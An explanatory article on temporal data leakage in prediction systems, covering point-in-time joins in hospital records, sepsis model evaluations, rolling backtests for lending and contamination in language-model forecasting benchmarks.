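Leakage can also change a field's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 12 papers on predicting civil war that came with complete code and data. They found leakage in four, the only four that claimed complex machine-learning models did better than logistic regression. Three had filled in missing values incorrectly, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models' advantage disappeared in three cases and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 AUC in the other. The errors were in the code and data, so nobody could have found them by reading the papers.

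### The audit, step by step

An audit for temporal leakage has four steps:

1. Fix the prediction time.
2. For every feature, record the time of the event and the knowledge time.
3. Rebuild each training row from what the database contained at the prediction time.
4. Do the same for the labels, and for the rule that decides which cases to include.

The invented hospital scores every ward patient at 8:00 each morning. The exact time matters because, if the plan said only "on the first day", one builder might include a result from noon and another might not.

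Step 2 takes longer because a single event can have several timestamps. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists five for a laboratory test: order, planned collection, actual collection, preliminary result and validated result. A feature should use the time when its value entered the system. For some bacterial tests, this is more than a day after the nurse took the sample.

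Times that people enter by hand are less reliable. Albu and colleagues describe a nurse who records a wound check at 10:13 and dates it 8:20. In another example, a nurse does a task at 9:12 and records it at 11:31, but the software files it under the scheduled time of 8:00. A large share of entries on the exact hour is a warning sign. The auditor should ask ward staff how they record each item, since a column called "time" could mean any of these times.

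If an item's storage time is missing, the cautious choice is to treat the item as known only from the end of the relevant shift, day or admission. The model will then be trained without some values that the live system would have had, so the test may understate the model's performance.

The same problem occurs outside medicine. If a borrower misses a payment to another lender in March and the credit bureau reports it in May, a bank's model cannot use the missed payment in April. *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (Ghani, Walsh and Wang) describes such delays, which can last a year, as fairly common.

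### A point-in-time join

Step 3 is called a point-in-time join. Suppose a nurse takes a blood sample on Monday at 6:00 for testing at an outside laboratory. A normal-looking result of 0.4 enters the hospital's database on Wednesday at 14:00. On Friday at 11:00 the laboratory corrects it to 4.0, a sign of serious infection. The patient moves to intensive care on Saturday afternoon.

A database that keeps both versions should contain these rows:

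| Version | Sample taken | Stored | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Monday 6:00 | Wednesday 14:00 | 0.4 |
| Correction | Monday 6:00 | Friday 11:00 | 4.0 |

The next table shows what the model would receive at 8:00 each morning under four methods. The first three use a database that has overwritten the original value, and a dash means the model has no result.

| Prediction at 8:00 | Join on sample time | Join on first storage time | Join on time of last change | Point-in-time join |
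|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Tuesday | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Wednesday | 4.0 | – | – | – |
| Thursday | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | 0.4 |
| Friday | 4.0 | 4.0 | – | 0.4 |
| Saturday | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With a join on sample time, the model appears to have a warning sign five days before the transfer. In use, it would have the sign for only a few hours before the transfer, after two mornings of false reassurance. Joining on the time the value was first stored still puts Friday's correction into Thursday's row. Joining on the time of the last change prevents this leak but hides a value that the live system had.

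The correct rule is short. Let each stored version $v$ of a result have an event time $e_v$ and a knowledge time $k_v$. For a prediction at time $t$, use

$$v^*(t) = \underset{v\,:\,k_v \le t}{\arg\max}\;(e_v, k_v),$$

where the comparison is by $e_v$ first and by $k_v$ only to break ties. In words, discard everything the system did not yet have, take the most recent event, and use its latest version. The order matters. If the patient had a second sample on Thursday and its result arrived that evening, Saturday's row should use that sample, even though the correction to Monday's sample arrived later.

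Totals and averages need the same treatment. A count of a patient's previous infections often leaks information from the future, because a carelessly written join will include the current infection.

### Labels and the choice of cases

Labels and features built from the same test need different timestamps. To predict kidney injury, which doctors diagnose from blood tests, the hospital should date the injury from when the nurse took the sample, because that is when the patient was ill. Albu and colleagues recommend this for outcomes in general. Features built from the test should use the time the result became available.

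The builders should also remove rows recorded after the event being predicted. A patient already in intensive care is easy to identify as having deteriorated, so including her gives the model credit for detecting what her doctors already know. Rows from just before the event can be nearly as bad. For example, a prediction of death is useless once the family has decided to withdraw care and doctors are about to disconnect the ventilator.

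The label's knowledge time determines which recent cases the builders can train on. The hospital's label covers the whole admission, so it becomes final at discharge. If the builders extract the data on 1 June, some patients admitted in May will still be in hospital. Counting them as having stayed well would create false labels. Leaving out only those patients would remove the longest stays from the most recent weeks. It is better to leave out all recent admissions, going back far enough that nearly every earlier patient has been discharged.

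Billing codes also cause problems as labels because they usually have no timestamp and may reflect what a hospital can charge for. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record software, used them to define sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection) for the first version of its sepsis model. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher who tested that model called a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise".

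Finally, the rule for including cases can use information from the future. A hospital might build a model for heart patients and select them by their discharge codes, but it would not have those codes on a patient's first morning. Excluding patients who later died has the same flaw. Albu and colleagues advise selecting patients by what is known at the first prediction, such as the reason for admission. Alternatively, predictions can start later, such as when the patient reaches the heart ward.

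### Looking for leaks that the audit missed

An audit relies on people describing the data correctly, so the builders should also test for leaks.

A suspiciously high score is the easiest sign to notice, but it only reveals large leaks. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the patients who deteriorate have a leaked sign, such as a request for an intensive-care bed, that no other patient has. The model will rank these patients above everyone who stays well. If it ranks the remaining patients with an AUC of $A$, the measured AUC will be

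$$q + (1-q)A.$$

With $A = 0.75$, this is 0.85 when $q = 40\%$, which ought to make people suspicious, but only 0.775 when $q = 10\%$, which looks like a modest success. Checking which features matter most can help detect smaller leaks. Albu and colleagues give the example of a model for bloodstream infection whose most important feature is a history of bloodstream infection, probably because the "history" includes the current admission.

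Builders can also remove suspect features, retrain the model and measure the change in accuracy. In *A taxonomy for detecting and preventing temporal data leakage*, Mishra, Rangari and colleagues (2026) did this for models that predict whether a software build will succeed, a build being the automated process of compiling and testing code. Removing features that would not exist before the build reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.7% on one dataset, but only from 83.8% to 83.3% on another. A large drop doesn't prove leakage, because removing a useful legitimate feature also lowers accuracy. A small drop may mean that other features carry the same leaked information. If Ramadan and colleagues had removed only the code for brain death, the code for palliative care would have remained, so it is better to remove related features as a group.

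For a more specific clue, the builders can move the knowledge time of a group of features later by one, three and then six hours, and measure the AUC each time. Suppose nurses usually enter their notes within three hours, and the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.77 with a three-hour delay but only to 0.76 with six. That pattern suggests that late notes were leaking. Genuine warning signs that appear only in the last few hours could also cause it, so someone should read a sample of the charts.

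A replay test can find errors in the code. The builders process an entire past admission at once, then process it again in steps, giving the program only the data up to each prediction time. Albu and colleagues recommend checking that both runs give the same results. Differences point to mistakes such as mishandled time zones or a join without a date limit. If the timestamps are wrong, both runs will be wrong in the same way and the test will miss the error.

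The best check uses live data. Each time the system makes a prediction, even one that nobody sees, it saves the feature values it received. A month later, the builders reconstruct the same rows from the database and compare them field by field. If an error affects 1% of rows, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected row, since $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. Kapoor and Narayanan note that a small live deployment is among the most common recommendations for finding leakage in commercial systems. But this check comes after the builders have worked on the model for months, and it cannot show how staff recorded data five years ago.

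Overwritten records are harder to deal with because no test can recover a value that the hospital has deleted. Most hospital systems do not keep a full history of changes, according to Albu and colleagues, and data extracts rarely include the history even where it exists. The live comparison can still show how often each field changes after the prediction. If a field rarely changes, overwriting probably matters little, unless the changes are concentrated among the sickest patients. The hospital can drop fields that change often, or start saving daily copies of the database. A year of copies would cover 50,000 admissions.

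### Features that reveal what doctors already suspect

A feature can pass all these checks and still be nearly useless. If a doctor orders a blood culture at 7:30, the order is in the database at 8:00 and the model may use it. But the doctor ordered the test because she already suspected an infection, so she will learn little from an alert that relies on the order.

The Epic sepsis model is the best-known example. Its first version, released in 2018, used antibiotics as a feature. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) studied 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis. They took the model's highest score from each stay up to a cut-off point, then repeated this with earlier cut-offs. The signs of clinical recognition in the last row are orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or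 a lactate test, which doctors often place when they suspect sepsis.

| Scores included | AUC | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before any sign of clinical recognition | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 84.8% of sepsis cases, doctors had ordered at least one of these before the patient met the criteria. Before that first order, the model's precision was about the same as that of flagging patients at random.

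Reliance on doctors' orders explains only part of the drop in the Epic model's AUC. Prediction is harder for any model earlier in a stay, when there is less information of every kind. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that did not use orders. When they moved the cut-off, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Perhaps 0.09 of Epic's 0.15 drop came from the harder task.

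Other hospitals had also found the first version weaker than advertised. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model, from studies with a total of 922,754 patients. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis. The first version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. The new version still raised many false alarms, with a precision between 13% and 26% when the threshold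 was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

This is a large improvement, but the label weakens the evidence. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. A patient whose sepsis everyone missed would count as not having it, and a model could score well by predicting what doctors were about to order. The alerts were also live, so they may have prompted some of the orders that defined the label. The researchers found no change in sepsis rates after launch, which is somewhat reassuring.

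Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem of live alerts by hiding the scores from doctors. Across 198,494 hospital visits and stays, the second version of the model had an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition of sepsis. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75, so the paper's claim of no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition is too generous. The model's average precision rose at the same time, which suggests that the mix of patients had changed too, so the size of the real loss is unclear.

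The method of evaluation can also use information from the future. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) first evaluated the second version of the model with a common method. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for each patient with sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians could not pick out those eight hours at the time, because they would not know when sepsis would begin. The method also ignores earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis. It gave an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5%. When the researchers instead evaluated each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and the precision was 4%.

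The difference is probably smaller for a hospital that adjusts the model to its own patients, which Tuttle and colleagues did not do. They also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, so they never compared a new arrival with a patient on their third day. In the other two studies, AUCs for individual predictions of sepsis within four or eight hours ranged from 0.75 to 0.86.

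Doctors' orders are sometimes good features. A manager deciding how many intensive-care beds to staff tonight can use every order in the database, because it doesn't matter whether the doctors already suspect something. The invented hospital's alerts, however, are supposed to reach doctors before they suspect anything. The model's builders should therefore report how well it performs before the first order that signals suspicion. They should also train a comparison model without such orders, to estimate how much of any drop in performance comes from having less data.

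## Backtesting on past data, including with language models

Once every input and label has the right knowledge time, the builders can test how well the system would have predicted past cases. The result depends heavily on how they split those cases into training and test sets.

### Why random splits mislead

People usually divide data into training and test sets by shuffling it. If cases arrive over time, shuffling puts some training cases in the same weeks as the test cases and others in later weeks. But once the model is in use, every training case will be older than the case it has to predict.

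Suppose a bank makes the same number of loans every month. In half of the months 2% of borrowers go on to default, and in the other half 10% do, depending on the economy. A model that learns each month's default rate and nothing about individual borrowers has an AUC of 0.68 on a random split, because 83% of the defaults but only 48% of the repaid loans come from bad months. When the bank uses the model on next month's applicants, nobody knows yet whether the month will be bad, so the model has to give them all the same score and its AUC is 0.5. Removing the date from the inputs wouldn't fix this, because the central bank's interest rate or the version of the application form can also identify the month.

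Xia, You and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Trading*, reviewed 80 studies of trading systems built on language models and found that 50 reported a data split that respects time order. Some of the other 30 may have used one without reporting it.

### The rolling backtest

In a rolling backtest, developers train the model on cases up to a cutoff date, test it on the next period, then move the cutoff forward and repeat. Each round simulates launching the model on that round's cutoff date.

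When outcomes take time to observe, the training data must end well before the launch. Suppose a bank predicts whether a borrower will default within 90 days of taking out a loan, and it wants to simulate a launch on 1 July 2025. The last loans it can train on are those made on 1 April, whose 90 days end on 30 June. It must leave out loans made from 2 April to 30 June, because their 90 days would not have ended before the launch.

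| Launch date | Train on loans made up to | Gap | Test on loans made | Last test label complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | 1 April | 2 April – 30 June | July – September | 29 December 2025 |
| 1 October 2025 | 2 July | 3 July – 30 September | October – December | 31 March 2026 |
| 1 January 2026 | 2 October | 3 October – 31 December | January – March | 29 June 2026 |

The gap is easy to forget because the finished database has a label for every loan. Suppose a large local employer closes in August 2025 and many of its workers default. If the builders include loans from June in the first round, the model will learn that this employer's workers are risky and will appear to predict the defaults among July's borrowers. If lenders report defaults 30 days late, the gap has to be 120 days.

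The gap usually lowers the score, but the live system will have the same gap. By 30 September, the newest loan in the first round's training data is 182 days old. If the bank plans to retrain every month, the test periods should also last a month, or the backtest will measure a model that is more out of date than the one the bank will use.

When the outcome period is fixed at 90 days, the gap removes every training case whose outcome period runs into the test period. When outcome periods vary in length, the builders can remove such cases one by one, which financial researchers call purging. If $T$ is the launch date and $k_i$ is the knowledge time of case $i$'s label, they train on case $i$ only if $k_i < T$.

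Purging is especially important when cases overlap. The invented hospital scores each patient every morning, so someone who arrives on 25 June and goes home on 8 July contributes 14 rows with the same label. The hospital must remove her June rows from the training data and keep her July rows in the test set. Otherwise, the model could match her July rows to her June rows by her age and unusual blood results, and repeat the label it had learned. Leaving a fixed gap between the training and test periods that is longer than nearly all stays avoids removing only the longest stays from the training data.

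Some builders instead use cross-validation, testing on each block of time in turn and training on all the others, including later ones. They then have to purge training data on both sides of the test block. For test loans made from July to September 2025, whose outcomes run until 29 December, they should drop training loans made from 2 April to 30 June and from 1 October to 29 December. Even then, the model learns from later economic conditions, so cross-validation can help compare designs but doesn't simulate a launch.

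### Expanding and sliding windows

As the launch date moves forward, the builders can keep all the old data (an expanding window) or drop the oldest (a sliding window). More data reduce random error, but older data may reflect conditions that have since changed.

A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose the bank makes 1,000 loans a month, about 5% of borrowers default, and the model only has to estimate the default rate for the next quarter. Loans from the middle of a six-month window are 7.5 months older than the middle of the test quarter, counting the gap. For a five-year window the difference is 34.5 months. The typical error of the estimate, in percentage points, is then:

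| Monthly rise in the default rate | Six-month window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.005 points | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 points | 0.47 | 1.73 |

The long window is more accurate when the rate is stable or rises slowly, but much less accurate when it rises fast. Real models estimate far more than one rate, so they need more data. A short window is also more likely to leave out rare events. For example, a bank that trains its model on the last two years may have no recession in its data.

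The backtest can help choose the window, but its scores are noisy, so the best of several windows may have come out ahead partly by chance. The builders should choose the window using the earlier rounds and keep the last few for the final measurement. They should also report the score for each round, since an average can hide one disastrous quarter. If a single slump covers four of twelve quarterly rounds, the backtest provides less evidence than the number of rounds suggests, because those four are not independent.

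### Language models that may have read the answers

A bank can retrain its own model for every round of a backtest, but not a commercial language model, which a developer has trained once on text up to some cutoff. Researchers have trained models on text from before a chosen date, but a model whose training text predates the answers to every test question is too outdated to substitute for a current one. Testers therefore use the finished model and either ask it about events after its cutoff or tell it to answer as if from an earlier date.

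*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that some questions in such tests give away their answers simply by being included. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a fair question in 2021. But she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that grading takes place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of questions in one published dataset had this flaw, as did at least 10% in another. Testers can avoid it by keeping a question only if they could have verified every possible answer by the grading date.

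Even a few such questions can matter. If honest forecasts would have scored 0.2 on them, getting them all right lowers the overall Brier score by 0.008 in the first dataset and 0.02 in the second. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in October 2025 that the best model tested scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.081.

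Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. One dataset included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the detail suggests that the answer is yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small model from 2021 on earlier questions from this dataset, without giving it any news. It chose the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it was right only 55% and 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

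Many forecasting systems search the web, and testers limit the search to pages from before the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues collected examples of this failing. A search for "wuhan" limited to before December 2018 prominently showed the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Even if the pages were old, a present-day search engine ranked them, so the ranking could reflect later events.

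In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date-limited searches return later information. They retrieved around 100 pages for each of about 390 Metaculus questions and had a language model judge whether the pages contained such information. On Google, 71% of questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. Leaks occurred because sites had updated old pages or added links to recent stories, and because some pages carried wrong dates. Pages could also leak information by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answered the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

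The researchers then had a language model forecast the answers to 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.108 with leaky pages, 0.242 with clean pages and 0.244 with no pages. The difference between leaky and clean pages overstates the average effect of leaks, because the researchers chose questions for which the search had revealed the answer. A system that reads ten pages per question would also encounter fewer leaks than one that reads 100. The same language model judged the leaks and made the forecasts, so any misreading could affect both parts of the study.

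Saving copies of web pages before the outcome is known keeps later edits out of a backtest. *OracleProto* (2026) describes two benchmarks that use such copies. In FutureSim, the forecasting agent searches a stored collection of news and has no internet access. The other benchmark sends queries to a live search engine but returns only saved pages, so the engine's current ranking can still leak hints about the outcome. Paleka and colleagues suggest ranking pages with simple word counts or older software, though the results may be less useful.

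**Training cutoffs.** Developers publish cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date, but a cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model saw no later data. The date may cover only the main training text and not later user feedback. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of a meeting between presidents Biden and Xi that month. They couldn't confirm a leak, because newspapers in October had discussed a possible meeting and the model might have guessed the date. The release date is a safer limit, as long as the developer doesn't later add news to the model's system prompt. But as the time between cutoff and release shrinks, fewer questions remain for a backtest.

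**Correlated bets.** Even without leakage, a forecaster can win a benchmark by betting on an event that affects many answers, such as an election. In Paleka and colleagues' simplified version, a hidden fair coin decides whether every question has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of a yes. An honest forecaster says 50% every time and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who always says two-thirds gets 0.22 if that is the true chance and 0.33 if it isn't. The average, 0.28, is worse than the honest forecaster's score, but if one entrant bets on each side, one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster on a long test. It is unclear whether current models do this. Testing on several separate periods, each with its own forecast date, makes a lucky bet harder to repeat.

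### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, testers suspect that it memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, by Zeyu Zhang and Bradly Stadie, shows that this comparison can't separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. The training data also provides more relevant background for events near the cutoff than for events a year later, which helps the model forecast the nearer events even without leakage.

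The researchers tested five leading models on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score measured relative to the human crowd's forecasts. The standard check would have flagged all four for leakage. The fifth model had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When the researchers limited all five models to that period, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

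More questions wouldn't solve the problem. Let $m$ be the model's observed average loss on questions from before the cutoff, $m_0$ the loss it would have had using only legitimate information, and $L$ the reduction due to leakage. Then

$$m = m_0 - L.$$

The backtest measures $m$, and many combinations of $m_0$ and $L$ give the same value. If the observed Brier score is 0.15, the score without leakage could in principle be anything from 0.15 to 1, so leakage could account for up to 0.85. A larger test measures the 0.15 more precisely but doesn't narrow that range. Equal scores on both sides of the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because a recency effect in the opposite direction could hide a leak.

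### How a partial memory improves the score

To estimate where leakage matters most, Zhang and Stadie assume that it pulls the forecast part of the way towards the true outcome. If $p$ is the honest forecast, $y$ is the outcome (1 or 0), and $w$ is the strength of the pull, the leaked forecast is

$$p' = (1-w)p + wy.$$

Its error is $p' - y = (1-w)(p-y)$, so the Brier loss falls from $(p-y)^2$ to $(1-w)^2(p-y)^2$. The reduction is

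$$(p-y)^2\,[1-(1-w)^2] = (p-y)^2\,w(2-w).$$

Suppose the honest forecast is 0.30, the outcome is yes, and knowledge of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to 1 ($w = 0.5$). The forecast rises to 0.65, and the squared loss falls from 0.49 to 0.1225, which is 75% of the reduction that fully knowing the answer would give. With $w = 0.3$, the figure is 51%.

If the outcome is no, the same pull lowers the forecast to 0.15 and the loss from 0.09 to 0.0225, a reduction of 0.0675, compared with 0.3675 when the outcome was yes. Leakage therefore improves scores most on questions with surprising outcomes, and a few leaks about these can distort a test more than many leaks about expected outcomes. This makes the percentage of contaminated questions a poor guide to the damage.

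### Two ways to measure the leak

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest, such as the model's training cutoff date. The model's forecasting skill should decline gradually across the cutoff, but it can have memorised only outcomes from before that date. If the loss jumps at the cutoff, the size of the jump estimates the leakage just before it. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity.

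This method needs an accurate cutoff and enough questions on both sides of it, and it doesn't measure leakage further back. A small jump is also hard to interpret. The training data may contain little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff, and some outcomes just after the cutoff were already nearly certain before it, both of which shrink the jump.

The other method uses a second model as a control. The control must not have seen the answers to any of the questions, and without leakage, both models' scores would have to change over time in the same way. Suppose the tested model has a Brier score of 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the control scores 0.17 and 0.21 on a similar mix of questions. The control's score rises by 0.04 because of recency, while the tested model's rises by 0.06. Leakage therefore accounts for the extra 0.02, and the tested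 model's adjusted score on the earlier questions is 0.16.

The control can be better or worse than the test model overall, but a weak control may show too little recency and make an uncontaminated model look contaminated. Deliberately using the old GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control raised the estimate for the main test model to 0.055, whereas the estimate was not significantly above zero with a better-matched control.

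Rephrasing the questions and checking how the answers relate to the errors can sometimes detect a leak, but can't measure it. This method also misses answers the model has fully memorised, and it failed a stability check on real data.

### Planted leaks and real models

These methods were tested on two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base. Both copies were trained on the same 95 million tokens of ordinary text, mixed with invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The reports included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The number of reports per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

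The two copies did about equally well when there were no reports on a question. The Brier score improved by about 0.01 with one report stating the outcome, by about 0.04 with 16 and by 0.063 with 64. With 64 reports, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The $w(2-w)$ formula predicted the gain within the margin of error in seven of ten groups of questions. It overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model absorbed less of the leaked information.

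At the artificial cutoff, the jump was 0.052 for the contaminated copy and 0.012 for the clean copy. The contaminated copy's average gain per question was 0.024, so the jump was about twice the actual inflation. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which taught the copy to lean towards "no" on every question and made its forecasts worse on later questions, where "yes" was more common. A jump can therefore reveal contamination without showing exactly how much it affected the score. The experiment also used one model and a light form of extra training, though another project that inserted test questions during full training found large effects too.

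The researchers also looked for leaks in commercial and open models. They found the clearest sign in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which has a stated cutoff of December 2025. They compared its backtest with forecasts that two earlier models from the same family had made before the outcomes. GPT-5.5's advantage over those models dropped by 0.078 at its cutoff (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

This is good evidence that some leakage occurred, but it doesn't reliably show how much. Only 60 questions fell on the earlier side of the cutoff, and some dates with no cutoff produced jumps as large as 0.048. A comparison with two other companies' models gave a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant. Those models had cutoffs in January 2026 and may have memorised some of the same answers, which would make the leakage look smaller than it was.

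That comparison also found no significant leak at the cutoffs of DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6 or GPT-5.4. With GPT-5 as a matched control, none of five models showed a significant leak after adjustment, although all five had seemed to do better on earlier questions. The smallest effects that the tests would probably have caught ranged from 0.053 to 0.111 in the comparison between companies and from 0.046 to 0.098 with the matched control. Most of these tests could easily have missed a leak like the planted one, so they rule out only large leaks.

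### Filtering the model's reasoning

Another approach tries to block leaked facts before they affect the forecast. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC that works in five steps:

1. A language model searches for pages from before the forecast date and drafts a forecast with reasons.
2. A checker splits the reasons into single claims and looks up when each became public.
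3. If any claim is too recent, the model searches again and writes a new draft.
4. The checker examines the new draft in the same way.
5. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the approved claims alone.

To measure leakage, the researchers had the model answer with different subsets of claims and estimated how much each claim affected the forecast. The leaked share is the part of this influence that comes from claims that were not yet public. The results below are for Qwen3.5-35B on 1,942 questions that resolved before its cutoff.

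| Method | Leaked share | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore later events | 5.2% | 0.195 |
| Instruction plus self-review | 1.6% | 0.201 |
| Date-limited search | 13.1% | 0.146 |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% | 0.161 |

TimeSPEC kept about two-thirds of the improvement from searching while removing most of the measured leakage. Filtering barely changed the score for US Supreme Court cases, where precedents and arguments are public before the ruling. But when the model had to rank shares by their returns from December 2019 to June 2020 without using any knowledge of COVID-19, its score fell from 0.704 with the simple instruction to 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Random ranking would score 0.5.

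The researchers call that fall a correction. Most of it probably is, but a checker that wrongly rejects legitimate claims would also lower the score. Leakage that the checker misses is harder to detect, because TimeSPEC blocks leaked facts from the written reasons without removing them from the model's memory. A model that remembers the pandemic could select true facts from 2019 about airlines' debts, and every claim would pass. A score from a filtered backtest is therefore more believable than one from an unfiltered backtest, but it still needs confirmation on events that have not happened yet.

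### Live benchmarks

In a live benchmark, forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so no model can have memorised the answers. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes one that collects new questions every day from nine sources, including prediction markets and economic data. The benchmark asks models and people for forecasts and updates its rankings as outcomes become known.

The main drawback is the wait for outcomes. The bank's first test quarter ends in September, but its last 90-day outcome arrives on 29 December, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Questions that resolve soon give faster results. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) reports a test of four models on all 104 matches of the five-week tournament. None of the models had a better Brier score than the betting market, and all four picked the same most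 likely result in 92% of matches.

A test of that size can reliably detect only large differences. If the gap between two forecasters' losses varies from match to match with a standard deviation of 0.2, a test on 104 matches can reliably detect an average difference of about 0.055. Detecting a difference of 0.01 would take roughly 3,100 independent questions. Using questions that resolve quickly also limits what the test covers, since skill at predicting next week's match may not carry over to next year's economy.

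Live scores can still mislead, because a model with web access can find the current market price and copy it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. After a correction for the number of tests, none beat the price it had received on market questions. Paleka and colleagues recommend giving every model the market price and measuring how much the model improves on that price. People can also plant false pages for a searching model to find. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes this weakness in another live benchmark.

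Comparisons between models and human forecasters depend on when the humans made their forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically level with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human results came from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but its objection is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for the autumn.

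A separate live tournament on Metaculus used current human forecasters. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best automated systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. The live result makes near-parity more believable than any backtest could. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence, treats earlier claims of parity as inconclusive because they relied on resolved questions and many of the researchers who made them admitted problems with leakage.

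For most teams, a sensible compromise is to use backtests to compare designs quickly and record live forecasts from the first day of the project. Some of the outcomes will then be known by the time the team has chosen a design.

### Reactions that the past does not contain

Even a backtest with perfect dates can't show how people will react to the new system, because nobody in the past saw its predictions. If the hypothetical hospital was already using an older warning score, its records contain reactions to that score instead.

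A bank backtesting a lending model has outcomes only for people it accepted, at the interest rates it charged them. A new model that accepts different people at different rates will produce loans unlike those in the backtest. A trading system can also change the market it trades in. Its backtest fills each order at a price that formed without that order, but in a real market a large purchase can push the price up before the purchase is complete.

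## Testing before launch whether predictions change outcomes

Before launch, the builders have to work out who will react to the system's predictions and how. Sometimes they can also measure the reaction, in a small experiment or in records from an earlier system.

### Drawing the path from prediction to record

The work starts with a diagram of what happens between a prediction and the data that people will later use to judge or retrain the model. At the invented hospital, the path has five steps:

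1. The model flags a patient at 8:00.
2. A nurse sees the alert and calls a doctor.
3. The doctor examines the patient and may order treatment.
4. The patient deteriorates or stays well.
5. The hospital's database stores the inputs, the treatment and the outcome.

The builders then draw an arrow from the action back to everything it changes. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes five kinds of feedback loop by what that arrow points to. Lending can involve all five at once.

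| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Example from lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up as a case | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them | Groups with many refusals stop applying |
| Individual | What the person is really like | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions | A loan makes someone more, or less, able to repay |
| Feature | The recorded inputs | A site measures viewing time, which depends on what it recommended | Repaying a loan raises the borrower's credit score |
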